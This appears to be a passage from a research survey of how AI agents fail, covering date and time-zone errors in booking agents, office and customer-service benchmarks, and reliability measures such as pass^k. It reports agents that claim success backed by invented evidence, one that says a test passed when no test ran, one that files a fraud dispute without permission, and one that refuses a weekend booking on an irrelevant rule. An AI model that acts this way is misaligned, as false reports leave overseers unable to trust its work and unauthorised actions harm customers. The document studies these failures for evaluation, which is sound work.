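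The two studies counted different kinds of fabrication, so it is a coincidence that both found it in 26% of failed runs. The Villanova researchers counted any invention that started a failure. Zhao and colleagues counted false claims of success that the agent backed with invented evidence. They describe this fabrication as a response to failure rather than a cause. In 84% of their cases, it began at or after the point where the run was already lost.

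How often fabrication is the first error also varies with the system's design. It was the origin in 39% of failed runs by CaptainAgent, where a manager assembles a team of agents with expert roles, but in only 7% of those by Magentic-One, which has a fixed team for browsing, files and code. If most fabrications occur late, an engineer can check claims of success at the end of a run. If most occur early, the agent needs a rule against storing a fact without its source.

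### Evidence that the agents did not use

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 32 of those, the evidence was already in the log when the error entered. Agents acted on the evidence in seven runs. In 60 of the 68 (88%), an agent received the evidence but did nothing about it. No agent mentioned it in 41 of these runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify an answer about nearby gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

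An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%). The flag usually came from the agent that had made the mistake or from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. There was some response in 34 runs, mostly a retry or a new plan. No response fully removed the faulty state, and four removed part of it. For example, Magentic-One's orchestrator could detect that the team was stuck in a loop, but its new plan would change the next action without correcting the false belief, and the loop came back in another form.

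Every run in the sample had failed, so the finding that no response worked is weak evidence that agents can't recover from errors. An agent that noticed and corrected its error would probably have succeeded, and its run would not be in the sample. Zhao and colleagues also read 610 successful runs, and in 71% of them the agent had recovered from at least one error. The median recovery took five steps.

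The comparison of successful and failed runs suggests that they differed more in how the agents reacted to signs of error than in whether those signs were visible. Visible signs appeared in 74% of the successful runs and 72% of the failed ones. Where they appeared, the agent responded to at least one while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. Part of this difference may come from the tasks, since a sign of error is easier to act on when the problem is easy.

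Few agents stopped once a run could no longer succeed. Zhao and colleagues found that 18% gave up quickly. Another 24% kept trying to fix a problem they had misdiagnosed, for a median of 21 more steps, and this accounted for 39% of wasted work. The rest repeated a failed approach, ran checks that could no longer change anything, or claimed success.

### Why "incorrect verification" does not tell an engineer what to fix

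Suppose the clinic from the earlier example adds a second agent to check bookings, and this checker approves an incorrect booking for 23 October. "Incorrect verification" describes the error accurately, but the clinic's engineer still has to find out what the checker should have looked at. If the booking agent invented the free slot, the checker needed to look at the calendar. If the booking agent misread "next Friday", the checker needed to see the patient's own message. If a manager agent passed on another patient's request, the booking might match that request perfectly, so the checker needed to verify that the manager had passed on the right one.

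The Villanova researchers also assigned each run in their sample its MAST labels, and found that runs with the same label had begun with different kinds of error. Of the 44 runs labeled "incorrect verification", 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, six with a corrupted handoff, four with a misread result and two with a defective task description. The other common labels covered a similar mixture.

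They also re-examined a log that Cemri and colleagues had published with human labels. In it, a group of agents was fixing a bug in the plotting software Matplotlib, where a slider blocked other controls. The testing agent ran a script that opened an interactive window it could not operate, so the only output was a message about fonts. Its report nevertheless listed the steps of a test, concluded that the problem "has been resolved", and added at the end that the output was "just an example". The planning agent thanked it for the results, stated that the solution had been tested, and closed the task.

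Human annotators labeled this run "disobey role specification" and "information withholding". An engineer acting on these labels might rewrite the agents' role descriptions, but the planner could still accept a claim about a test that never took place. The Villanova researchers propose that the planner accept a claim of testing only after reading the test record directly.

### Faults in the software around the model

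A label that names the agent responsible for a failure can also be wrong. While annotating Magentic-One's runs, the Villanova researchers noticed that many ended after the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator. The orchestrator crashed, and the script running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The researchers searched all the raw Who&When logs for this crash and found it in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs. In 25 of those, the script supplied the answer, and for 21 of the 25, the human labels name an agent other than the orchestrator. Some of those agents may well have made mistakes earlier in the run, but retraining them would not have prevented the crash. This finding comes from a text search and doesn't depend on Claude's annotations.

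Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied faults in the surrounding software. They used bug reports and code fixes instead of logs, so they could often see what change fixed a fault. They sampled 385 of 13,602 such items from 40 open-source projects and sorted the faults into 34 types. The most common root causes were components that expected data in different formats (28%) and changes in other software that a project relied on (22%).

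Some of these faults could produce an erroneous action without any mistake by the model. In the agent framework Agno, a mismatch with how a model provider streams its responses caused tools to run more than once. Shah and colleagues also found that wrong time values typically came from faulty conversions of dates and times. Such faults could make the clinic's agent book a patient twice, or at the wrong hour, even after a correct tool call.

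To check their list of fault types, the researchers surveyed 145 practitioners, who rated its relevance at 3.97 out of 5 on average. About 84% said the list covered the faults they had met. One respondent objected that in many failures the model's output "looks correct but is logically wrong", and bug reports, like incident reports, probably miss many of these. Only 24 of the sampled faults showed up as odd behaviour by an agent. Those faults were harder to explain. While 93% of installation errors traced back to a changed dependency, the most common cause of odd behaviour, poor handling of the agent's stored state, accounted for half of the cases.

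Someone who reads only run logs will therefore tend to trace errors to bad decisions, while someone who reads only bug reports will tend to trace them to mismatched software. Neither collection is a random sample of what goes wrong in deployed agents.

### Which controls would have reached the errors

For each of the 95 runs, Claude also listed the kinds of control that could have detected the error and acted on what the error had corrupted, then picked the most direct one.

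| Control | How it works | Runs in which it would have reached the error | Runs in which it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | A separate model reads evidence that the agent did not use | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| Task contract | The goal, limits and permissions are set before the run and stay fixed | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Check against the environment | The agent looks up the actual state before relying on a belief | 41 (43%) | 17 |
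| Stall rule | Software stops or escalates a run that makes no progress | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Provenance | Every stored fact must carry its source | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | A person examines the evidence and can veto an action | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Runtime policy | Fixed rules block forbidden tool calls | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests | A program compares the result with a requirement | 20 (21%) | 8 |
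| Coordination protocol | Software enforces rules for handoffs between agents | 18 (19%) | 4 |
| Information-flow separation | Untrusted data cannot steer the agent's actions | 4 (4%) | 1 |
| Checkpoint and restore | Software returns the agent to a saved state | 1 (1%) | 0 |

These figures are judgements about what a control could have caught. The Villanova researchers acknowledge that they did not re-run any agent with a control in place. The 74% for an independent judge needs particular caution because Claude knew that each run had failed and could read to the end, while a judge working during a run would have to spot the telling detail without that knowledge. The sample also contains no successful runs, so it cannot show how many correct actions such a judge would have stopped.

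The low figure for saved states also needs context. In response to a separate question, Claude judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan or the instructions, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

The case of the renamed account, which is not among the 95, shows why one control may not be enough. The Villanova researchers suggest three controls for it: a rule against changing the directory, a check that the recipient matches the name in the message, and a limit on identical waiting turns. The waiting limit would have saved most of the 22 minutes, and the recipient check might have rescued the task, but neither would have restored the account's name. Only the rule against changing the directory would have prevented the wrong entry.

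That run changed a record in a shared system. The Villanova researchers state that none of the 95 runs in the sample altered a shared or third-party system, and they count 92 in which no action touched one. Most of these failures are wrong or missing answers from agents working in closed test environments. It is unclear how well the figures apply to bookings and refunds, partly because a log ends when the run does, while a wrong booking may be discovered only days later.

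## Controlled tests of dates, times and calendars

Wrong appointment dates rarely appear in incident reports, but they suit controlled tests because anyone who knows which date the user meant can check whether the agent got it right.

An agent can understand a request but calculate the wrong weekday, date or hour, or it can misread the request and calculate correctly from that misreading. Ordinary date software can prevent the calculation errors but not the misreadings, because it has no information about what the user meant.

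### Why dates are difficult

A language model has no clock, so the surrounding software has to supply the current date and time. *ConDABench* (2025), a benchmark for data analysis, notes that models don't know the current date unless their input mentions it. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes CareConnect, a clinic-booking agent that is built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and has the current date and time in its standing instructions.

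Without that information, a model may assume a year from its training data and match dates to the wrong weekdays. For example, 31 October was a Friday in 2025 but is a Saturday in 2026. An agent that looks for a Friday in the 2025 calendar but writes 2026 in the tool call will book a Saturday.

A date supplied once can also become outdated. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested whether agents account for the time that passes between messages. When the messages carried no timestamps, the agents' decisions about tool use matched human preferences about as often as random guesses. With timestamps added, the decisions still did not align with human preferences. Suppose the clinic's patient returns to the same conversation on Thursday 22 October and asks to come "tomorrow" instead. If the agent still works from Wednesday's date, it will look for a slot on Thursday, the day she is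 writing.

The date 5/11 means 5 November to a British reader and 11 May to an American. Swapping day and month gives a valid but different date for 132 days of the year, or about 36%. An agent that swaps them in 30/10 will trigger an error message, because there is no thirtieth month, but if it swaps them in 5/11 it will book the wrong day without an error.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes counting days within one month as easy, but unaided calculation as unreliable when it involves month ends, leap years or weekdays. From 25 February to 10 March is 14 days in a leap year such as 2024 and 13 days in other years. Time zones add another step because software often stores times in UTC, the worldwide reference time, and converts them for display. London is one hour ahead of UTC in summer and the same as UTC in winter.

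*Agent-Diff* (2026), which tests agents on business software, groups wrong date calculations, time-zone confusion and mix-ups between past and future events in one error category, and puts guessing a default without checking in another. Engineers need the two kept separate because a better date function would not help an agent that guessed which day the user wanted.

### The clinic request in full

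On Wednesday 21 October 2026, the clinic's patient asked for "next Friday at 9", so the agent first has to decide whether that means the 23rd or the 30th.

*ASPERA* (Coca, Gaynor and colleagues, 2025), a test of digital assistants, accepts either reading of "next Friday" when a user asks about a colleague's free time. The grading instructions in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) accept every valid reading of an ambiguous date format. This is a fair way to grade a question, but a booking needs a single date, and this patient means the 30th. A model could score full marks under these rules and still book many people on the wrong day.

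Date tools don't help with this choice. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* includes three: one adds days to a date, one counts the days between two dates, and one returns the weekday. If the clinic's agent had the same tools and looked up the weekdays of 23 and 30 October 2026, it would get Friday for both. No further calculation can show which date the patient wants.

Even if the agent correctly chooses the 30th, it still has to convert 9:00 in London to UTC by subtracting the offset, the number of hours local time is ahead of UTC. On the day of the conversation the offset is one hour, written +01:00. UK clocks go back on Sunday 25 October, so by the 30th the offset is zero, and 9:00 in London is 09:00 UTC. If the agent copies +01:00 from the current time in its instructions, it subtracts an hour and stores 08:00 UTC. The calendar then applies the correct winter offset and shows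 the appointment at 8:00, so the patient, who expects a 9:00 appointment, arrives an hour late.

| What the agent does | Time stored (UTC) | What the clinic's calendar shows | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and calculates correctly | 30 October, 09:00 | Friday 30 October, 9:00 | None |
| Takes "next Friday" to mean the 23rd | 23 October, 08:00 | Friday 23 October, 9:00 | Interpretation |
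| Keeps the summer offset for the 30th | 30 October, 08:00 | Friday 30 October, 8:00 | Calculation |
| Uses the weekdays of 2025 | 31 October, 09:00 | Saturday 31 October, 9:00 | Calculation, from a wrong year |

All the wrong entries are valid, so the booking software raises no error if the clinic is open at those times and the slots are free.

The offset error is also easy to miss in testing because it appears only when someone books across a clock change. A developer who tests the agent in July with appointments for the same week will not see it. The error disappears after 25 October and returns in the opposite direction in March, when an agent that keeps the winter offset will book April appointments an hour late.

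A date library, ready-made code for such calculations, solves the offset problem if it includes time-zone rules. The agent passes it the local time, 9:00, and the zone name, Europe/London, and the library finds the offset for that day.

CareConnect leaves the model even less to calculate. One tool returns the free slots for a given date, each with an identifier, and the booking tool takes that identifier, so the model doesn't have to convert a time such as 9:00. The model must still choose which date to search, so this design would not prevent a booking for the wrong Friday.

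### How well models calculate

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), by researchers at the universities of Isfahan, Oxford and Tehran, introduces CivilTime-Bench, a test of the calendar and clock rules that people live by. Its questions ask models to:

- add minutes or hours to a local time, including across a clock change;
- handle an hour that a clock change skips or repeats (in London, 1:30 a.m. occurs twice on 25 October 2026);
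- convert between time zones, including those with odd offsets such as Kathmandu's +05:45, and across the international date line;
- count business days and number the weeks of a year;
- turn phrases such as "next Monday" or "two Fridays from now" into dates;
- give the start and end of a period, or find a day that meets a condition, such as the first weekday after the 15th of next month.

A program generated 10,000 questions from templates. GPT-5 Pro wrote another 500 that imitate users' everyday requests, with varied wording, and three people checked them. The scorer standardizes the format of each answer and marks it correct only if it exactly matches the answer key, so an error of one minute counts the same as an error of a year.

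| Model | Synthetic questions | Natural wording | Natural wording, best score with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 76.9% | 73.2% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.3% | 57.8% | 71.2% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 40.8% | 28.0% | 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 19.0% | 17.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.4% | 10.2% | 51.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.8% | 12.0% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 42.2% |

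GPT-5-nano and Gemini answered a sample of 1,000 synthetic questions, and the other models answered all 10,000. Llama's scores of zero are weak evidence about its arithmetic, because the version tested had not been trained to follow instructions and often repeated the question instead of answering.

All seven models are small or old. A company that deploys a booking agent today could use a much stronger model, so these scores are a poor estimate of the agent's error rate. They are more relevant to companies that choose small models to save money or to run them on their own computers.

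Some of the low scores reflect bad formatting. Gemma put only 57% of its answers to the naturally worded questions in a valid format. When the prompt spelled out the formats and conventions, that share rose to 100%, but only 30% of its answers were correct. In a deployed agent, valid formatting could make errors harder to notice, since the booking software would no longer reject them.

The researchers also trained several of the smaller models on about 60,000 synthetic questions. Four of them then scored between 74.6% and 86.6% on new synthetic questions. Three of those four also had valid results on naturally worded questions, where they scored only 36.6% to 45.2%. They had learned the templates much better than the underlying rules. A developer who tests a fine-tuned booking agent only on requests built from its training templates could badly overestimate its accuracy.

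Some wrong answers are close enough to look plausible. After training, Mistral's median error on natural wording was 30 minutes, counting only answers the scorer could compare with a correct time. A receptionist would probably notice an appointment at 3 a.m., but not one at 9:30 that should have been at 9:00.

The benchmark also partly tests interpretation. It has a single correct answer for phrases such as "next Monday", whereas Coca and colleagues allow two for "next Friday". Unless the question states which convention applies, the benchmark would mark a model wrong for reading the phrase the other way, even if its arithmetic was correct.

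*When 1+1 ≠ 2* recommends date libraries for real scheduling, but it did not test any model with one, so it doesn't measure how much one would help. The researchers used such a library to produce the synthetic answer key, and ordinary code can do all of this arithmetic if it has the right inputs.

But that code can also contain errors, such as the faulty time conversions that Shah and colleagues found. In another example, the benchmark's own answer key lists the same time twice for 964 of the 1,134 synthetic questions about ambiguous times, although the format is meant for two different times. Time-zone rules also change, so the researchers advise developers to record which version of the rules they use and to repeat their tests when it changes.

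### From chat messages to calendar entries

The questions in CivilTime-Bench ask for a date directly, but in ordinary work an agent often has to find the date in a conversation and decide whether it calls for any action. *PROEVENT* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) tests this with an agent that reads a user's chats and keeps a timetable up to date without being told to make each change. At regular intervals, the agent receives the new messages and can add, change or delete events.

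The test's 1,279 cases run over several intervals and are built from 1,249 synthetic chats. In these chats, friends and colleagues propose times, change their minds and discuss other things, sometimes in several conversations at once. An event counts as correct only if every detail matches, including the time, place and participants.

GPT-5.1 got 57.3% of events right but only 26.7% of whole timetables. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better, with 57.7% and 27.2%. People got 94.4% of events and 90.5% of timetables right on the same task. OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.1, so the gap may be smaller today.

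Weaker models sometimes fail because they miscalculate dates. Li and colleagues compared errors by GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, and found that only Qwen made mistakes converting weekdays to dates. In one example, set on Monday 15 December 2025, a user plans to try a fitness class on Thursday at the same time their last session started. Qwen correctly took 16:00 from the earlier session but entered the class for Friday 19 December. Li and colleagues suggest giving such models a calendar or calculator tool.

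GPT-5.1 also failed in ways that such a tool would not fix. When one participant said he would no longer attend an event, it removed his name from the list of participants but left the event in his timetable. When someone wrote to "invite the same people", it did not update the participants. Li and colleagues took a set of cases like the second one and replaced the indirect wording with explicit details such as names. The share of necessary changes that GPT-5.1 made rose from 56% to 76%. When they instead added to the chat a prompt that called for an update, the share rose to 88%. The model could apparently make most of these changes but often failed to infer from the conversation that they were needed.

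The models also made unnecessary changes. GPT-5.1 changed the timetable in 24% of the intervals that required no change, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 96.5%. An action can be erroneous even if the date is calculated correctly, such as adding a calendar entry for a dinner that friends discussed and then dropped.

### An assistant with date functions

The agents in ASPERA did have date software. Coca and colleagues, most of them at Apple, simulated a company with a calendar, a staff directory and a room-booking system. The agents' library of functions includes 22 for dates and times. The agent answers each request by writing a short program that uses the library, and a second program checks whether the calendar ends up as the user wanted.

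Across 250 tasks, OpenAI's o1 succeeded 80% of the time and GPT-4o 45%. Both got all ten of the simplest requests right, such as scheduling an event on a given date. On ten requests with complex time expressions, o1 succeeded in 63% of attempts and GPT-4o in 20%. These tasks involve more than dates. One asks the agent to find a fortnightly meeting, remove two people and add the newest sales hire, so an agent could fail it without misreading any time. Both models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones. On WorkBench, a test of office tasks, frontier models now find the right calendar slot.

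One failure shows what date functions leave open. A user asks for mentorship sessions every two weeks with the people who report to his own reports, starting next Monday at 2 p.m. To carry this out, the agent has to:

1. find the right people in the staff directory;
2. work out the date of next Monday;
3. create a repeating event with a start, a frequency and a list of participants.

The user gave no end date, but the agent invented one and scheduled the sessions for only six months. Its program ran without an error, and every session in the calendar looked normal. A user who doesn't check when the series ends won't notice the mistake until the sessions stop half a year later. Using a date function doesn't prevent this mistake, because the function can correctly calculate an end date that the user never requested.

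Coca and colleagues found that more capable models made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of their errors were of this type, where the program runs without an error message but does the wrong thing. Weaker models more often wrote programs that crashed.

Asking the user when unsure can also lead to errors. In another ASPERA task, a user wanted a team party ten days before Christmas. The agent had been instructed not to schedule meetings at weekends unless the user explicitly stated the date, and the agent asked for a different day. Coca and colleagues count this as an error because they consider the weekend rule irrelevant to the request.

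### Choosing between meetings

Even when every date is clear, an agent may have to decide which of several overlapping meetings to keep. *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces CalConflictBench to test this. It contains a year-long calendar for each of ten invented users in two invented organisations. At each of 1,040 decisions, the agent sees a set of overlapping events, five in the main comparison, and must accept exactly one.

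Each user has hidden priorities, such as putting deadlines ahead of routine meetings. The agent has to infer them from up to 20 past rounds.

GPT-5 and Qwen3-30B-Think, a reasoning model from Alibaba, each chose the wrong event in 35% of decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong in 38%, and the small Llama 3.1 8B in 65%. Choosing at random among five events would be wrong 80% of the time. These models have newer successors.

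The agents barely improved with experience. GPT-5's error rate was only about 9% lower, in relative terms, in the last quarter of the year than in the first. Showing Qwen3-8B more past decisions did not reliably help it. The researchers then trained an agent to keep a written list of the user's priorities and revise it after each round. They report that its average error rate was 55% lower than the strongest alternative's. The training and test data came from the same kind of generator, so it is unclear how well the method would work for real people, whose priorities are less tidy.

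A wrong choice here is less clearly an erroneous action than booking the wrong Friday, because the user never stated the priority and might not have been able to state it in advance. But the agent still declined a meeting that the user would have attended, and the organizer has no reason to think that a machine misjudged its importance. A date library could not have prevented this, because the times of all five events were correct.

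### Wrong dates in deployed agents

A limited search of research papers found no measured rate of wrong dates in deployed booking or voice agents. Tests of complete booking agents don't provide one either. CareConnect completed 91.8% of 680 simulated scenarios, some of which used phrases such as "tomorrow" and "next Monday". But the scenarios also included parking questions and emergencies that the agent had to recognise, so the 8.2% it didn't complete is not its rate of wrong appointments.

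The nearest figures from real use come from Hippocratic AI, a company whose voice agents call patients. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) reports appointment-booking error rates of 13.7% for the company's main model alone, 0.1% when the full system checks that model's work, and 23.1% for GPT-4o. These are the company's own figures for its own product, and they cover booking errors in general.

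One of the system's checks queries the scheduling software during the call to confirm that a booking exists and to repair mismatches. This should catch an agent that announces a booking it never made, but it might miss a misunderstood date. If the agent tells the patient "next Friday" and enters 23 October, the software will confirm the booking for 23 October even if the patient has a different Friday in mind.

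To measure how often an agent books the wrong date, a company would have to compare its bookings with what callers meant, for example by having people listen to a random sample of recorded calls. Even a careful listener could not always tell which Friday a caller had in mind. Counting the appointments that patients miss or move soon after booking would take less work, but patients also miss and move appointments for reasons unrelated to the agent.

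## Controlled tests of office and customer-service work

Whoever writes a test decides in advance what the customer wants, so nobody has to guess afterwards which Friday a caller had in mind.

### How to test an agent that acts

The agent works in a sandbox, a copy of the business system filled with invented records, where it can cancel orders and send emails without affecting anyone. Software resets the copy before every run, because a booking left over from one run could change the outcome of the next.

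In the simplest tests, the agent receives one complete request and nobody answers its questions. In others, a second language model, called the simulated user, plays the customer. It works from a description of a person and their goal, and reveals details as the conversation goes on. The agent also receives written rules, such as a refund policy, which it must follow even if the customer asks for an exception.

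In the state check after the run, a program compares the records with the state they should be in, whatever the agent says it did. If the clinic's patient wants an appointment at 9:00 on Friday 30 October and the rules call for one confirmation email, the correct result is one new booking, one sent email and no other change.

| What the agent did | What it told the patient | What changed in the records | Result of the check |
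|---|---|---|---|
| Booked the slot and sent one email | "You are booked" | One booking, one email | Pass |
| Tried to book, but the tool call failed | "You are booked" | Nothing | Fail: no booking or email |
| Booked the slot and sent the email twice | "You are booked" | One booking, two emails | Fail: one email too many |
| Moved another patient to free the slot | "You are booked" | One booking, one email, one moved appointment | Fail: another patient's appointment changed |

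The agent's message is the same in all four runs. A program that only checked for a booking on 30 October would catch the false report of success in the second row but pass the last two runs. It would also have to compare the other records to catch the extra email or the displaced patient. Researchers call unwanted changes like these side effects.

*Agent-Diff* does this by saving the records before and after each run and listing every entry the agent added, deleted or modified. Each task specifies the required changes and the fields that may change automatically, such as the time of the last update. Any other change means the agent fails the task, even if it also did everything the user asked. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of customer-management work, specifies prohibited effects alongside the intended ones. On its own, a list of prohibited effects covers only the harms its author has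 thought of.

*Agent-Diff* tested nine models on 224 tasks in copies of four products, including Google Calendar and the messaging service Slack. Without documentation for the software, DeepSeek-v3.2 passed 76% of the tasks and Llama 4 Scout passed 29%. In one failed run, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to collect research files in a "hub", a shared space in the file service Box. It tried a different feature, received empty responses and reported success.

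### WorkBench in 2024 and 2026

WorkBench, a test of office work, first appeared in 2024. Styles and Miller (2026) reran it in June 2026 with 24 models released since March 2023 and reported the results in *WorkBench Revisited*. The sandbox contains a calendar with 300 events, an inbox with 500 emails, a database of 200 customers, a project board with 300 tasks, and 500 records of website traffic.

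The 690 tasks come from templates, with ten tasks per template. The agent has 26 tools and up to 20 steps for each task. In one task, the agent must check whether a colleague has overdue work and, if so, book a meeting with him. A program grades the final state of the sandbox. The side-effect rate is the share of tasks in which the agent took a harmful wrong action, such as emailing the wrong person.

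| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks with side effects | Share of failed tasks that had side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original 2024 result) | 43% | 26% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 31.3% | 38.7% | 56% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 38.3% | 44.3% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 15.1% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 84.3% | 13.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 3.9% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.5% | 2.9% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 2.5% | 65% |
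| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 1.9% | 81% |

The last column, which follows from the other figures, contradicts Styles and Miller's conclusion that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways. Fable 5 failed only 16 tasks, but 13 of those failures had harmful side effects. Harmful actions have become much rarer since 2024, yet when a leading model does fail, it is more likely to do damage than GPT-4 was. One likely reason is that many of GPT-4's failures were badly formatted tool calls, which changed nothing.

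Models that complete more tasks generally cause fewer side effects, but GPT-5.1 caused them in 18% of tasks and Mistral Medium 3.5 in 30%, though both completed about 60% of the tasks. Qwen3.5 caused side effects in 21% of tasks and cost about a third of a cent per task, compared with 36 cents for Fable 5.

The best models no longer make three of the six most common types of error from 2024, which were getting the format of tool calls wrong, missing a free calendar slot and updating the wrong event. They also almost never send emails to wrong addresses. Earlier models often sent emails to addresses that imitated a placeholder in a tool's description, and Styles and Miller saw GPT-5.5 do this once.

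Agents still misuse search and misread the data they retrieve. Most search tools in WorkBench return no more than five results, as their descriptions state, but a model that received exactly five calendar events assumed it had seen them all. In the task about overdue work, the agent booked the meeting even though the colleague had two unfinished tasks due that day and none past due.

Some of the remaining errors are debatable. One task asks the agent to check the growth in engaged users and to act "if it grew by more than average session duration". The answer key compares the growth rate of engaged users with that of average session duration. Claude Opus 4.8 compared a growth rate with a length of time, which is odd, but a person might well read the sentence the same way.

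The rise from 43% to 97.7% also overstates the progress. Styles and Miller corrected errors in the test and replaced the 2024 method of extracting tool calls from free text. Under the same conditions, GPT-4 scored 49% on the old tasks and 57% on the corrected ones, so 57% is the fairer starting point. Newer models may also have seen the tasks and answers in training, because both have been public since 2024.

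A score near 98% does not carry over to harder office work. *AutomationBench*, by Shepard and Salimans (2026) of the automation company Zapier, contains tasks that span several applications and include misleading records. In April 2026 the best models scored below 10%. In September Artificial Analysis, an AI evaluation company, tested models on 657 unpublished tasks from this benchmark. GPT-6 Astra met every objective without breaking a rule in 41.6% of them, and Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to WorkBench's leader, did so in 32.1%.

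### The τ-bench family

Unlike WorkBench, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has agents talk to a customer, played by GPT-4, in 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The test comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents.

In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items from her order. If the rules allow only the return or the exchange, she prefers the one that saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes only if the return of the bottle is the sole change to the database and the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The test includes the messages because checking the database can't show what the agent told the customer.

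An agent can break a rule and still pass. Yao and colleagues point out that it might return the bottle without asking the customer for the confirmation the policy requires, and the final database would look the same. Runs graded as successes can therefore contain the breaches of procedure that Advani mentions.

In 2024 GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Later versions of the benchmark added telecom support, where the customer also has tools and the agent has to explain how to use them. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on the English tasks and on its own Japanese version. After one scoring fault was corrected, the best English results were 87.3% for airline tasks, 88.9% for retail and 98.5% for telecom.

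These domains no longer separate the leading models well, but a newer banking domain is harder. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) added it in *τ-Knowledge* because most existing tests covered either searching documents or using tools, but not both. The agent has to find the rules in about 700 linked documents. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), a program can grade all but one of the domain's 97 tasks without a model judge.

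On Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, GPT-5.2 scored 25.5%, the best result when the benchmark launched in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 37.4% some months later. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now lists Qwen3.8 Max first, with 51.3%. Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty, since the best models at launch reached only about 40% even when the researchers gave them those documents.

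Many models also completed the banking task and then took extra actions. In an example from Sierra, the agent ordered the replacement card the customer needed but also filed a fraud dispute without permission. This run would have passed a check for the card order alone.

Speech makes the work even harder. In Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, text agents with extended reasoning completed about 85% of the tasks. Voice agents from three providers completed 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% in realistic conditions, where simulated callers had accents, spoke over noisy lines and interrupted the agent. Many calls failed at the identity check, because an agent that mishears one letter of a name or an email address can't find the customer's record. Sierra published these results early in 2026, so newer voice models may do better.

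### Average success and repeated success

All the success rates so far are averages. They don't show whether an agent that handled a refund correctly today would handle the same refund correctly tomorrow. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for this purpose, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts. If it succeeds in c of n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is

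pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight trials, and k is 4. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight trials, and 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 15/70, or 0.21. Raising the success rate of 0.75 to the fourth power would give 0.32, but with few trials that method overestimates on average.

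A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. It is suitable when a programmer can generate several drafts, test them and keep the one that works, but not when a failed attempt has real effects, such as cancelling a passenger's ticket.

Two agents with the same 90% average success rate can have very different pass^8 scores. If an agent fails any task one time in ten, at random, its pass^8 is 0.9 to the eighth power, or 0.43. If it always fails the same tenth of the tasks and always succeeds at the others, its pass^8 is 0.90.

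Running every task once doesn't distinguish the erratic agent from the predictable one. If the company runs every task twice, the erratic agent's two results will differ on about 18% of the tasks, while the predictable agent's will never differ. A developer who repeats a task that the erratic agent has failed will see it succeed nine times out of ten, and may wrongly conclude that the problem has gone away. The predictable agent's failures show up in the first run, as long as the test includes the kind of task it fails.

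The company can deploy the predictable agent for the work it does well and send the rest to staff, provided the company can recognise difficult requests when they arrive. If it can't, the agent will fail the same customers however often they try again, and its error rate will rise whenever their kind of request becomes more common.

The company has no particular group of tasks to withhold from the erratic agent, so it has to check every important action or accept some errors. A second attempt will usually work, but somebody has to notice that the first one failed, and repeating a booking that partly succeeded can leave two entries in the calendar.

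Real agents fall between these extremes. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built Thinkingbox, a test with 507 workflows from areas such as hotel bookings and insurance claims, and ran each workflow 20 times with each of 18 models. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs overall. It succeeded in all 20 runs on 47.5% of the workflows (its pass^20), and in about 36% of runs on the others. If it had failed at random at the same rate on every workflow, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%.

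Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, behaved more like the erratic agent. It succeeded at least once in 20 runs on 89% of the tasks, but every time on only 11%. On the 78% where its results varied, a single run could have shown either success or failure. Li and colleagues add that in many failed runs the agent made valid changes to the records and finished without an error, so the absence of error messages was weak evidence that it had done the job.

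### Measuring consistency by itself

An agent can score badly on pass^k by being inconsistent or by being consistently wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency separately. They run each task five times, compute (2p − 1)², where p is the task's success rate, and average the result over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With enough runs, the predictable agent would score 1 and the erratic one 0.64, although both have the same average success rate.

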